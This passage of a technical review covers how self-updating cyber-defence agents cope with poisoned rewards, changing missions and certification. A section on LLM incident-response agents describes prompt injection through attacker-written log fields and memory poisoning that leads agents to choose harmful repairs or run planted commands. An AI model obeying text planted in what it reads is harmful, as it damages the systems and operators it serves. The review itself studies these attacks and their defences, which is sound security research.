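Now suppose that nobody fakes anything, but the opponent changes and isolation really does earn −1 every time. The agent should switch as soon as possible:

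| How the agent combines the 21 outcomes | Estimate after 4 false outcomes | Real outcomes of −1 before it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.46 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, without the 4 highest and 4 lowest | 0.80 | 6 |
| Median | 0.80 | 11 |

The agent cannot tell false outcomes from real ones, so a method that ignores ten false outcomes also ignores the first ten real ones after the malware changes. If each outcome takes two minutes to check, as in CyberForce, the agent needs 6 minutes to switch with the mean and 22 minutes with the median. The average criminal intruder reaches a second machine in 29 minutes. An attacker who can fake 11 of the 21 outcomes also controls the median.

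The median also doesn't reflect rare disasters. If a response earns 0.8 on 20 of 21 occasions and −10 on the other, because the attacker disrupts the operational server, the median is still 0.8, although the mean falls to 0.29.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) adds a trimmed mean to Q-learning. For each state and action, the method estimates the average reward from past rewards after limiting the effect of extreme values, then rejects any estimate outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. Maity and Mitra assume that each reward has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of being false, and they put no limit on how extreme a false reward can be. More data reduce the error in the Q values, but only down to a floor of order √ε, so cutting ε to a quarter of its value only halves the floor. They prove that no method can avoid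 this floor.

This result assumes that false rewards occur at random, so it does not cover an attacker who saves them for one important action. It also assumes that the agent sees the true state and that the true rewards never change.

Other methods protect training on recorded data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise during training so that a small set of poisoned records cannot change the policy much. The method could guarantee at least half the normal performance with up to 7.17% of the recorded games poisoned in the video game Freeway, and up to 2.05% in Breakout. The earlier method *COPA* (2022) could guarantee this in Freeway for only 0.008%. More noise gave stronger protection but worse play, and the heaviest noise cut one learner's Breakout score without poisoning from 385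 to 268. The paper tests the guarantee only on games. The method also relies on about two million recorded steps per game, so it suits preparation before a mission better than learning during an attack.

### Preparing for the worst plausible rewards

An agent could also try to infer which true rewards might lie behind the false ones it sees. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the environment completely and wants the agent to adopt a particular policy. The attacker changes the rewards only as much as needed to make that policy the best by a chosen margin. The alternative policies whose scores the attacker had to lower therefore end up exactly that margin below the target policy, which leaves a trace of the attack.

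Take a single decision in which isolation is worth 0.8 and a honeypot 0.2, and the attacker wants the honeypot to look better by 0.1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers isolation to 0.45 and raises the honeypot to 0.55. An agent that knows the margin can recognise the gap of exactly 0.1. It concludes that isolation is really worth 0.45 + x and the honeypot 0.55 − x, for some unknown x of zero or more. If it chooses isolation with probability p, its expected reward is

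0.55 − 0.1p + x(2p − 1)

If p is below one half, a large x makes this arbitrarily bad. If p is one half or more, the worst case is x = 0, and the reward is then highest at p = 0.5. The agent therefore chooses each response half the time and earns 0.50 on average. Without the defence it would always choose the honeypot and earn 0.20, and with the true rewards it would earn 0.80.

In problems with several steps, the method also accounts for how each action affects later states. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In an example with four states, it scored 0.03 under the true rewards, compared with −0.42 for the attacker's policy and 0.34 for the best policy. (The paper's caption swaps the attacker's two scores, but only this order fits its conclusion that the defence helped.)

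The agent will rarely know the margin, so it has to assume an upper limit. If the attacker uses a larger margin, the agent doesn't detect the attack and adopts the attacker's policy. With a limit of 0.2 in the example, an attacker could succeed with a margin of 0.3 by moving each reward by 0.45 instead of 0.35. If the limit is too high, the agent may defend itself against an attack that never happened. If 0.45 and 0.55 were the true values, splitting its choices would earn 0.50 instead of 0.55.

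The other tests used toy problems with 9 and 18 states, and random noise added after the attack weakened the defence by hiding the exact gap. The method also requires a model of how actions change the state, which Kott and colleagues thought nobody could write down for a real network. Its main assumption would fail if an attacker changed more rewards than necessary, whether from ignorance or to avoid leaving a trace.

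### When nobody knows how much feedback is false

Other theoretical work makes no assumption about the attacker's aim and considers only how much the attacker changes the feedback. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) defines the total corruption, C, as the sum over all steps of the largest change to any action's reward. Some standard bandit methods fail even when C is small, because they discard actions after a few early trials and an attacker needs to corrupt only the rewards from those trials.

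One remedy is to run several learners in parallel. The fastest chooses most of the actions and tolerates little corruption. A learner that acts on one step in 50 receives, on average, a fiftieth of the corruption, but also a fiftieth of the data. When a slow learner rules out an action, the faster ones drop it too. The system's regret grows in proportion to the total corruption, C. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improves this guarantee and also does not require the agent to know C.

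In reinforcement learning, false feedback can also misrepresent what an action leads to. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, run learners that each assume a different C and compare their results. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after T episodes is at most

√T + C

With 10,000 episodes and C = 50, this is 150. An earlier guarantee, in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), grows roughly as C√T + C², which is 7,500. Both figures ignore constants that matter for a defender. The bound for one of the learners that Wei and colleagues use includes the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of actions. With just 10 states and 4 actions, this amounts to 400 episodes' worth of reward, so the bound guarantees nothing to an agent that has only a few attempts.

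The guarantee also requires the attacker to decide on each corruption before seeing the agent's current action, but malware can often see a response before deciding how to react. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who does see the action. If C is unknown, its method stays close to optimal while C is below about √T, where T is now the number of steps. Above that, any method that is close to optimal on clean data can have regret proportional to T. Over 10,000 steps, √T is 100, so faking about 1% of the outcomes could be enough to cause this, again ignoring constants.

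Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) explain in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* that an efficient agent rarely tries actions that look bad, so an attacker can hide the best action by faking the results of those few tries. An agent that explored more would be harder to fool, but it would lose reward even when nobody attacked.

If a designer can put an upper limit on C, the agent can give less weight to outcomes about which it is very uncertain. He and colleagues use the weight

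w = min(1, α/u)

where u is the agent's uncertainty about the action and α is a constant, which the designer makes smaller to tolerate more corruption. With α = 0.2, an outcome for an action with u = 1 counts for only a fifth of a normal one. Kim and colleagues show that overestimating C keeps their guarantee valid but can increase the regret. Against a new attacker, unfamiliar responses may be the ones the agent most needs to learn about, and this rule makes it learn about them slowly.

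Two 2026 papers, neither involving a cyber-defence agent, find the same loss in other settings. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* describes a simulation of 80,000 steps in which the learner did not know C. At the highest corruption level, relative regret rose by 1.3 percentage points for the robust method and 2.6 for an ordinary one, but the robust method did visibly worse on clean data. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* proves that a seller who sets prices without knowing C must incur some extra loss if the guarantee has to hold with high probability.

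These guarantees usually measure regret against the rewards before corruption. If the opponent has changed, the new rewards are the true ones, but they would still count as corruption under the theory. An agent could then satisfy the guarantee by continuing to do what used to work. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) connects research on corruption and changing environments, and notes that in some cases the best bounds in both areas still allow regret to grow in proportion to time.

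### Testing an update and undoing it

An agent in the field can still test policy changes before using them. It can train a copy of its policy while the original stays in control, then test the copy in a simulator or on stored cases that live feedback cannot alter. Such a test would have caught the worst case of forgetting that Sylvester and de Lemos measured. But 17-hour trials like those on the emulated industrial network would take too long during an attack, so the test has to be fast.

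Testing the agent against familiar attackers shows whether it has kept its old skills, but not whether what it has just learned is true. A strict test can also block a valuable update. A rule rejecting any update that increased the agent's penalty against an old attacker by more than 10% would have rejected all four retrained versions of KEEP, including the one that had learned to stop the attacker with both new actions. A looser test would accept them but could also accept poisoned updates that do moderate damage, and either test could miss a backdoor.

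If a bad update gets through, the agent can roll back to a saved policy, provided that malware could not alter the saved copy. Intrusions often go undiscovered for two weeks or more, so last week's copy may already be poisoned, and the agent may need a much older one that lacks everything it has correctly learned since. The agent must also remove the false records, or it will learn the same errors again. If it has labelled each record with its source and time, it can discard those from a compromised machine and retrain on the rest. Any anomaly detector that has been updating itself must be rolled back and retrained in the same way.

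An attacker might fake a drop in performance to trigger a rollback to an old policy that it knows how to beat. The decision to roll back should therefore depend on evidence that is harder to fake than ordinary feedback, such as a network switch's own records. Rolling back restores only the policy, so a file that the agent wrongly deleted stays deleted.

A designer might let the agent learn quickly about actions that are easy to reverse, but require much stronger evidence before it changes its rules for deleting files or shutting down a server. The agent could then respond to a new opponent after only a few outcomes, while a few faked outcomes could do only limited harm. This suggestion is untested, and it leaves open who should authorise the more serious changes.

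## Can language-model agents adapt without retraining?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are set during training, and on its context, the text it has just read. A defence agent that uses a language model can therefore change its behaviour after reading a new log entry, even though its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning.

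Any policy that uses recent observations adapts in this sense, including the behaviour tree that checks its last five observations at every step. A language model can use much more information, because its context can hold anything people can write down. The agent can read new logs, revise a written guess about the attack, look up notes on past incidents, or simulate several responses before choosing one.

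Learning from text in the context doesn't overwrite old skills, so it avoids the forgetting that Sylvester and de Lemos measured. Deleting a piece of text from the context also removes its influence on later predictions. But when text leaves the context, the agent loses what it learned from it, unless it has saved a note. The weights still determine how the model interprets the text, so a model that knows little about industrial controllers will not become an expert by reading a few alerts from one.

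### Choosing a response by simulating recovery

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, describe a planner that combines retrieval with simulation. They presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The planner uses DeepSeek-R1-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading models. Before deployment, the researchers fine-tuned the model's weights on 68,000 pairs of instructions and answers about incidents. They made 500 of these pairs from attacks on their own test network and generated the rest with two larger models, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3.

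The planner describes progress with six yes-or-no values: whether it has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. When an incident occurs, it works as follows:

1. It extracts identifiers from the logs, such as the catalogue number of a vulnerability, and looks them up in an online threat-intelligence service.
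2. The model proposes three possible actions.
3. For each action, the model simulates three recoveries, predicting the six values after each step until all are "yes".
4. The planner selects the action with the shortest average simulated recovery and repeats the process for the next step.

The lookup gives the model information newer than its training data. In the researchers' example, a model whose training data end in 2020 must respond to a vulnerability discovered in 2021. The lookup lets it suggest measures specific to that vulnerability, whereas otherwise it could only suggest isolating the machine.

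The simulations are a form of rollout, with the language model serving as its own simulator. Their purpose is to filter out hallucinated actions, which here means actions that make no progress towards recovery, such as patching a flaw that does not exist. If at least one of the three proposals is useful, the planner provably avoids the hallucinated ones when it runs enough simulations and

δ > 2ηJ(J′ + 1)

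Here δ is the smallest amount by which a useful action shortens the expected recovery, η is the total error in the model's predicted probabilities, and J and J′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. If both times are six steps and every useful action saves one step, η must be below 1/84, so the errors across an action's possible outcomes can total only about 1.2 percentage points. Few models of a real network are likely to be that accurate. In the experiment, hallucinations became rarer as the planner considered more proposals, but more slowly than the theory predicts when its conditions hold.

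The researchers tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets, plus five false alarms. "Recovery time" in their results is the number of actions, with each unnecessary action counting twice:

| Planner | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 4.1% |
| Without simulation | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |
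| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The full method needed 17% fewer actions than Gemini 2.5, the best of the larger models. The paper's headline figure of 22% matches the comparison with o3. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, contributed the most. Retrieval is the only one of the three components that brings in new knowledge during an incident, but it contributed the least, possibly because the test incidents were old enough for the model to know about them already.

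### Revising a plan after feedback

A planner can also use disagreement among its own proposals as a sign that it needs more information. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, have the model predict how many steps would remain after each of three proposed actions. They then calculate

consistency = exp(−0.9 × the variance of the three predictions)

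If the consistency is 0.9 or less, the planner does not act. For predictions of 5, 5 and 6 steps, the variance is 0.22 and the consistency is 0.82, so a one-step disagreement is enough to stop it. The planner then gets feedback on its preferred action, for example by trying it in a digital twin or consulting an expert. It adds a written explanation of why the action would or would not work to the model's context and prompts the model for new proposals.

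On the same 25 incidents, this planner averaged 12.02 actions. Without the option to hold back, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The planner asked for feedback an average of 2.24 times, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. In a separate test of repeated feedback, it found a nearly optimal action after about eight rounds. The reinforcement-learning experiments took hundreds of thousands of steps, but each round of feedback here supplied a reliable explanation, which is much more informative than a reward.

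But proposals can agree and still be wrong, because all three may be based on the same mistaken idea of the attacker. The researchers used 100 known hallucinations to choose a threshold that should let through no more than 5% of such mistakes. That guarantee depends on future mistakes resembling those 100, and a new kind of attacker could easily cause different ones.

A related agent, described in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), guesses which tactics the attacker is using, then predicts the type and priority of the coming alerts. If the real alerts differ substantially from the predicted ones, a larger model, GPT-5.2, compares the two sets and suggests other tactics, which the agent uses to plan again. This resembles how COL updates its conjectures, except that a language model's judgement replaces Bayes' rule. GPT-5.2 must choose from a list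 of candidate tactics, so the agent may still lack a correct explanation if the attacker's tactics are not on the list.

The agent recovered up to 23% faster than three larger models, again measured in actions rather than minutes. But revising the guess improved the results only modestly, much less than fine-tuning or simulation did. Gao and her co-authors suggest that the incidents were too short for revision to matter, since most needed only about five actions. The comparison of alerts may also be unreliable, because the model's predictions had F1 scores of 74 to 88 out of 100 for the most common combinations of attack tactics but only 57 for normal activity. A mismatch may therefore come from ordinary traffic rather than a wrong guess about the attacker.

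### Testing commands in a digital twin

The planners above mostly rely on a language model to predict whether an action will work. Gao, Li and Hammar instead run the proposed commands in a digital twin (*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, August 2026). In their system, a conventional planner decides which server to recover first, and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model writes the commands for that server.

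To choose the recovery order, the system first prompts the language model ten times to identify the attacker's tactics and techniques, and keeps those that appear in more than half of the answers. It tries these techniques in the twin to estimate how easily the attack could spread from each server to the next. The planner then simulates different orders and favours those that do not delay the recovery of important servers. For the chosen server, the language model proposes commands and simulates the rest of the recovery. The system tests the commands in the twin, rejects those that do not run, and measures how long the others take. After each action, the model updates its estimate of which servers are safe.

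Scripted attacks compromised three, four or all five servers in the test network, and the researchers ran each method 50 times. Their system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other leading models did so in less than 75%, even though they received the same recovery order. The system's commands also took 15.1% less time to run on average. The 2025 planner, which simulates recoveries but doesn't test commands in a twin, recovered the network in only 50% to 65% of runs. This suggests that testing commands helps a lot, though other differences between the systems may also explain part of the gap.

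The comparison favours the twin because the researchers measured recovery on the twin itself, where a command that passed the check would meet the same conditions again. A copy of a real network may have a different software version from the original or lack a connection that the command needs.

The system also depends heavily on its first guess about the attacker. On logged incidents, the model's F1 score was 96 out of 100 for recognising that an attacker was running malicious code, but only 46 each for recognising privilege escalation and network exploration. It did worst on tactics that were rare in its training data, so it would probably struggle with new ones too. If the guess is wrong, the system tests the wrong techniques and may choose a poor recovery order. Gao and her co-authors leave correcting the guess to future work, and suggest doing so by comparing predicted alerts with actual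 ones, as the earlier agent does.

### How strong is the evidence of adaptation?

Most of the attacks in these tests were familiar from training. The researchers built their training data from attacks that included Shellshock, a flaw made public in 2014. Shellshock also appears in one of the four test datasets and in all three attacks on the digital twin. Two other flaws, from 2015 and 2017, appear in both the training attacks and that same test dataset. The results therefore show that the models can apply known responses to different logs, but provide little evidence of how they would handle attacks unlike any they have trained on.

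The 2025 planner's performance in CAGE Challenge 2 is better evidence of flexibility, because the planner did about as well as PPO without the 10 to 20 minutes of training that PPO needed for each incident. However, the researchers left out the decoy actions, and the challenge's attackers are scripted. The recorded incidents could not react to the planner at all, so the logs cannot show whether isolating a machine would have made a real attacker switch to another route.

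Speed is a more immediate problem. The agent that compares alerts took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one A100, a powerful data-centre processor. NotPetya took about a third of that time to spread through Maersk's network. The digital-twin study leaves out the time for planning, running the language model and testing commands, so its 15.1% saving does not show that the whole response would be faster. Several processors in parallel could shorten the delay, but a small vehicle may not have room or power for them.

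The 14-billion-parameter model could fit on an isolated device. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 7 gigabytes, though it needs more memory while running. Other parts of these systems are harder to isolate. The 2025 planner looks up vulnerabilities online, and the agent that revises its guess sends the alerts to GPT-5.2. A vehicle could carry a copy of a vulnerability database, but the copy would lack any vulnerabilities discovered after the vehicle left. The digital-twin system needs no outside language model, but the vehicle would have to carry the twin.

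### When the attacker writes the text

An agent that learns from logs also reads text that the attacker may have written. The log entry for a failed login, for example, may contain whatever the attacker typed as a username. An attacker can use this for prompt injection, which means planting text that leads a language model to do something its operator did not intend. The planted text can completely change the agent's next decision without changing its weights.

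Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, measured this risk for agents that diagnose and repair faults in online services. The attacker could use only the service's public interface. The planted text led the agent to choose a harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials. It gave a believable but false explanation of a fault and proposed a repair that would weaken the system. In a separate test, crude orders to ignore previous instructions failed in every trial. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models, and the attack worked somewhat less often on GPT-4.1.

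Models differ greatly in how they respond to commands planted in the text they read. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) planted commands in cloud logs and tested eight models. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it issued some other risky command in 19.4%. Telling the models to investigate without repairing anything reduced the rate to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the others. An autonomous defender cannot use that remedy because its job is to act. Three filters designed to detect planted instructions each caught at most one of the 32 malicious texts.

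Removing untrusted text worked better in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Before deployment, their tool sends marked inputs through the service to find which log fields record them. A filter replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels before the agent reads the logs. This blocked the attacks without making the agent noticeably worse at diagnosing faults. But a defender against intrusions may need some of the removed text, because it can reveal which flaw the attacker is trying to exploit. The filter is also designed for attackers outside the system, so it offers little protection against false entries from a captured machine.

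Simulating a response may not help if the model running the simulation already relies on the false explanation. Testing in a digital twin would rule out a planted command that does not run, but might not rule out one that restores service while leaving a hidden weakness. The planner experiments did not include planted text, so it is unclear how much these checks protect against it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent may store facts, records of past actions and their outcomes, or reusable procedures. An attacker who gets one false entry into this memory may influence the agent long after the text that introduced it has gone. For example, the attacker can invent a record of a successful repair, which the agent later retrieves and copies. If the agent refines its procedures after each use, it may treat a harmful step as proven because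 the step ran without an error, much as a classifier becomes more confident by training on its own wrong labels.

Poisoning attacks succeeded about half the time on average in Dash and colleagues' tests of two general-purpose assistants. Agents that wrote to memory and consulted it more readily were easier to exploit, so the behaviour that helps an agent learn from experience also exposes it to attack. Summaries are a particular risk, because an agent often condenses its logs before storing them. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that one kind of planted text corrupted 96% of a small model's incident summaries. Restricting the output to fixed templates reduced this to 38%.

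Cleaning the memory helps, but many attacks still succeed. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned entries moved their answers towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. The cleaning method reduced the rate to 27%, while accuracy without an attack was about 93%. It stopped most of the simplest attacks but missed 37% of the hardest. *SMSR* (2026) cites an earlier attack in which 10 poisoned entries out of 110 made up 48% of what the agent retrieved. Genuine entries dilute the poisoned ones, so a newly deployed agent, which has few genuine entries, may be especially vulnerable. None of these tests involved an agent defending a network, and *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) warns that some of the highest published success rates come from idealised conditions.

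If each memory entry is labelled with its source, a poisoned memory is easier to repair than poisoned weights because the agent can delete the suspect entries without retraining. Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to track where entries came from. Summaries make tracking harder because one summary may combine logs from several machines. To repair it, the agent would need to keep the original logs and rewrite the summary without the suspect ones.

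## What if the mission changes, and how much may the agent change itself?

An agent can identify malware correctly and still choose the wrong response, because the right response also depends on what the defended system is doing. Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that malware is running on a vehicle's navigation computer. Restarting the computer from a clean copy would remove any malware. This would delay a mechanic by a few minutes if the vehicle were in the garage, but it would leave the crew without navigation if they were driving, perhaps within range of the enemy. The agent could also disconnect the computer from the rest of the vehicle, which would limit the damage but leave any malware running.

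In made-up units, let a restart cost 1 in the garage and 40 on the move. Malware that the agent leaves alone costs 20 in the garage and 50 on the move. Disconnecting the computer costs 1 in the garage and 5 on the move, and halves the damage. The expected costs are then:

| Response | In the garage | On the move |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |
| Disconnect | 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 | 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 20 |
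| Restart | 1 | 40 |

The agent should restart the computer when the vehicle is in the garage and disconnect it when the vehicle is moving. The malware and the alerts are the same in both cases. In the earlier notation, T stays the same and only the reward changes, so a detector that looks for unusual alerts would not detect the change.

A single reward averaged over time in the garage and on the move does not solve the problem. If the vehicle spends 90% of its time in the garage, the average penalties are 13.8 for doing nothing, 8.3 for disconnecting and 4.9 for restarting. An agent that minimised this average would always restart the computer, even on the move, when restarting is the worst of the three responses.

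### Telling the agent what matters

The simplest remedy is to change the weights in the reward along with the mission. Kott and colleagues include a sketch of an agent that runs decoy servers and receives a penalty for each one according to the share of free resources the decoy uses. The penalty for a decoy that needs 2 units is 0.1 when 20 units are free and 0.5 when only 4 are. Nobody has to tell this agent that the system is busy, but the method works only for needs that a sensor can measure.

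O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, prepared a separate policy for each set of priorities. They enlarged the CAGE Challenge 2 network and kept two scores over 512 steps against Meander. One was the usual CAGE score, and the other counted the network services that simulated users could reach. Restoring a machine closes any services that the defender had opened there, so the two scores can conflict. The researchers trained 11 policies, shifting the weight from security to access in steps of 0.1. These are the average scores for three of them:

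| Weight on security and access | Security score | Access score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 and 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

The mixed policy doubled the users' access but increased the security penalty by 69%. Ignoring security altogether added only 14% more access and nearly quadrupled the penalty. In example runs, swapping one extreme policy for the other at step 256 changed the defender's behaviour accordingly.

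Each policy took about four hours to train, so training 11 was feasible. With the same steps of 0.1, three scores instead of two would require 66 policies, and four would require 286, or about 48 days of training. A single network that takes the desired scores as an input would avoid this, and O'Driscoll and colleagues trained one for 48 hours. It behaved much the same whatever scores they requested. They suspect that it couldn't distinguish the effects of good decisions from luck, because the attacker and the users both act partly at random.

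Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, give the policy a goal instead of target scores. The defender either meets the goal by the end of an episode or does not. A separate number, x, measures side effects such as unnecessary actions and failed user requests. The reward is

r = 1/(2e^(x²)), plus 0.5 if the defender meets the goal

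With no side effects, the defender earns 1 for meeting the goal and 0.5 for missing it. If x = 1, it earns 0.68 for meeting the goal and 0.18 for missing it. The defender therefore always earns more in an episode where it meets the goal than in one where it misses, however bad the side effects. For the vehicle, the goal could be "no malware remains" in the garage and "navigation keeps working" on the move.

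Because the formula turns any goal into a reward, the researchers could write 43 pairs of goals and side-effect measures without designing each reward by hand. The easiest goal was to respond in any way to an attack, and one of the hardest was to trick the attacker into believing it had won. They chose six goals that the agent could learn reasonably well and compared five ways of presenting the goal to the network. A simple code with one input per goal did slightly better than the others. The agent had practised all six goals, and its goal never changed during an episode.

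The paper's other main result concerns attacks that were not part of an agent's training. One agent trained on tasks of increasing difficulty, including data theft and ransomware but not denial of service. On a network of 200 machines, it handled a denial-of-service attack better than an agent trained only on that attack. However, the agent with narrower training gave users better service when there was no attack.

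### How detailed should the reward be?

A designer who sets a penalty for every outcome has many chances to get one wrong. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether simpler rewards work better. A dense reward, like the CAGE formula, penalises many things at every step. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations. For example, it might give 1 point for each step on which the attacker controls no machine.

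The researchers trained 25 defenders with each reward and tested each one for 1,000 episodes. To compare them on equal terms, they counted the most machines compromised at once during each step, including any that the defender cleaned before the step ended. In Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which they linked 2 to 50 machines in a chain, defenders trained with the best sparse reward averaged 2.0 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 for those trained with the standard dense reward. The gap was much smaller in a corrected version of CAGE Challenge 2, where the averages were 1.29 and 1.41. Defenders trained with sparse rewards also restored machines less often, even though their reward did not penalise restoring.

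Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, but whether their CAGE results support this depends on the mission. With the best sparse reward, the attacker gained privileged access 22.28 times per episode, mostly on user computers, compared with 34.12 times with the standard reward. But the attacker also disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03. If every instance of privileged access does equal harm, the sparse reward is better only if one disruption does less harm than about 47 of them. The factory's operators may consider a disruption far worse than that. In the worst 5% of episodes, the sparse reward also left more machines compromised (3.11 against 2.02).

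A sparse reward also has to reflect the right goal. Rewarding the agent for every step without malware would work while the vehicle is in the garage. Once the vehicle is moving, the same reward would encourage the agent to restart the navigation computer, because losing navigation would not reduce its reward.

### Fixed limits and learned rewards

A designer can instead forbid some actions outright. Molina-Markham and his co-authors already filter out actions that are impossible in the current situation, and the same mechanism could stop the agent from restarting the navigation computer while the vehicle is moving. This limit needs no training and applies as soon as the vehicle sets off.

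The limit can also prevent the agent from choosing the best response. Suppose new malware can steer the vehicle off the road, so that leaving it alone causes a loss of 200 instead of 50. At the same 60% suspicion, the expected loss would be 120 for doing nothing, 65 for disconnecting and 40 for restarting. An agent that had correctly learned how dangerous the malware was would still have to disconnect the computer, with an expected loss 25 higher than if it restarted it.

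To apply the limit, the agent must also know whether the vehicle is moving. If that information comes from the navigation computer, malware there could lift the limit by falsely reporting that the vehicle is parked. Readings from a separately wired wheel sensor would be harder to fake.

The most flexible option is to let the agent learn the reward itself. Kott and colleagues suggest that it could observe a teacher, either a human expert or another agent, and work out what reward would explain the teacher's choices. But a few examples usually fit many rewards. Suppose a technician in the garage restarts a computer at 10% suspicion and leaves it alone at 3%. If the penalty for malware is 20, the agent can infer that the penalty for a restart is between 0.6 and 2, but it learns nothing about the penalty for a restart while the vehicle is moving.

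Kott and his co-authors consider this method most useful during training, and warn that the added flexibility may not suit every use. They also suggest using it to model an attacker, which might help when the attacker's aim has changed. In the field, however, the agent may have no teacher, and an attacker who faked the examples could change the agent's goal.

### Three settings for learning during a mission

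The NATO group described three settings for learning in the field:

| Setting | What is gained | What can go wrong | Computing power and communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | The agent keeps the policy that people tested, and an attacker cannot poison it in the field | The agent meets new malware with old knowledge | Enough power to run the policy, and up-to-date knowledge before departure |
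| Learning that only reports | Later missions and other vehicles benefit | The vehicle under attack does not benefit, and false records may mislead the laboratory | Storage, some power for analysis, and a link during or after the mission |
| Learning that changes behaviour and goals | The agent can adapt during the attack | Poisoning, forgetting, or goals that no commander chose | Enough power to learn on board, or a reliable link to computers elsewhere |

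An agent that does not learn can still carry information about its mission, such as a map of the network it will protect. This helps with a planned change of mission, but not with a surprise. KEEP, which does not learn, faced such a surprise when it met the attacker with two new actions.

An agent that only reports can compress its findings, store them, and send them when its vehicle returns to a safer area. Sending them immediately would warn other vehicles sooner but could reveal the vehicle's position. The delay also gives a laboratory time to check the findings before any agent acts on them.

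The computing power needed for full learning depends on the method. Updating one Q value takes a few multiplications, while FOE-Dreamer trained for three days on a graphics processor. According to an appendix to the report by Kott and colleagues, advanced learning agents are expected to need considerable space, electricity and cooling, and an agent relying on remote computers would be severely impaired when it lost the connection.

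A designer could let the agent change its behaviour but not its goals. The agent could then learn that a certain alert means a 60% chance of malware instead of 20%, while the commander kept control of how much weight each outcome gets. This would stop an attacker from training the agent to treat navigation as unimportant. It would not help with malware like NotPetya, because the agent would keep using the old weight.

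### Who approves a change?

Kott and colleagues point out that training an agent before deployment changes it, and they call for new ways to certify the changed agent. Learning in the field makes certification harder, because the agent may change after every outcome and nobody may be able to inspect it. But if an agent never changes, its knowledge may go out of date while it remains certified.

The appendix is more doubtful, calling it debatable whether autonomous agents justify the extra staff training and certification for some systems with unreliable communications. As one safeguard, it proposes running three versions of the agent and taking a majority vote. If each version independently made mistakes on 5% of decisions, the majority would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if all three had learned from the same false feedback, they would probably make the same mistakes, and voting would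 help little.

American policy generally requires new tests after a change, although the main directive excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and so does not apply to cyber-defence agents. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons, including those that can select and attack targets without further human input. It is still a useful guide to how the department, since renamed the Department of War, treats systems that change after fielding. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change requires testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads this as covering changes resulting from machine learning. A modified weapon also needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms or missions differ substantially from those they approved.

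Such testing would never end for an agent that updates itself after every outcome. But the directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogramme a weapon's algorithms with new data, and it favours automated testing where feasible. One way to meet both demands would be to certify the learning procedure and the limits on what it may change, then test each update automatically. It is unclear whether the department would accept this.

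The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and an annual review. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, so the requirements may have changed since.

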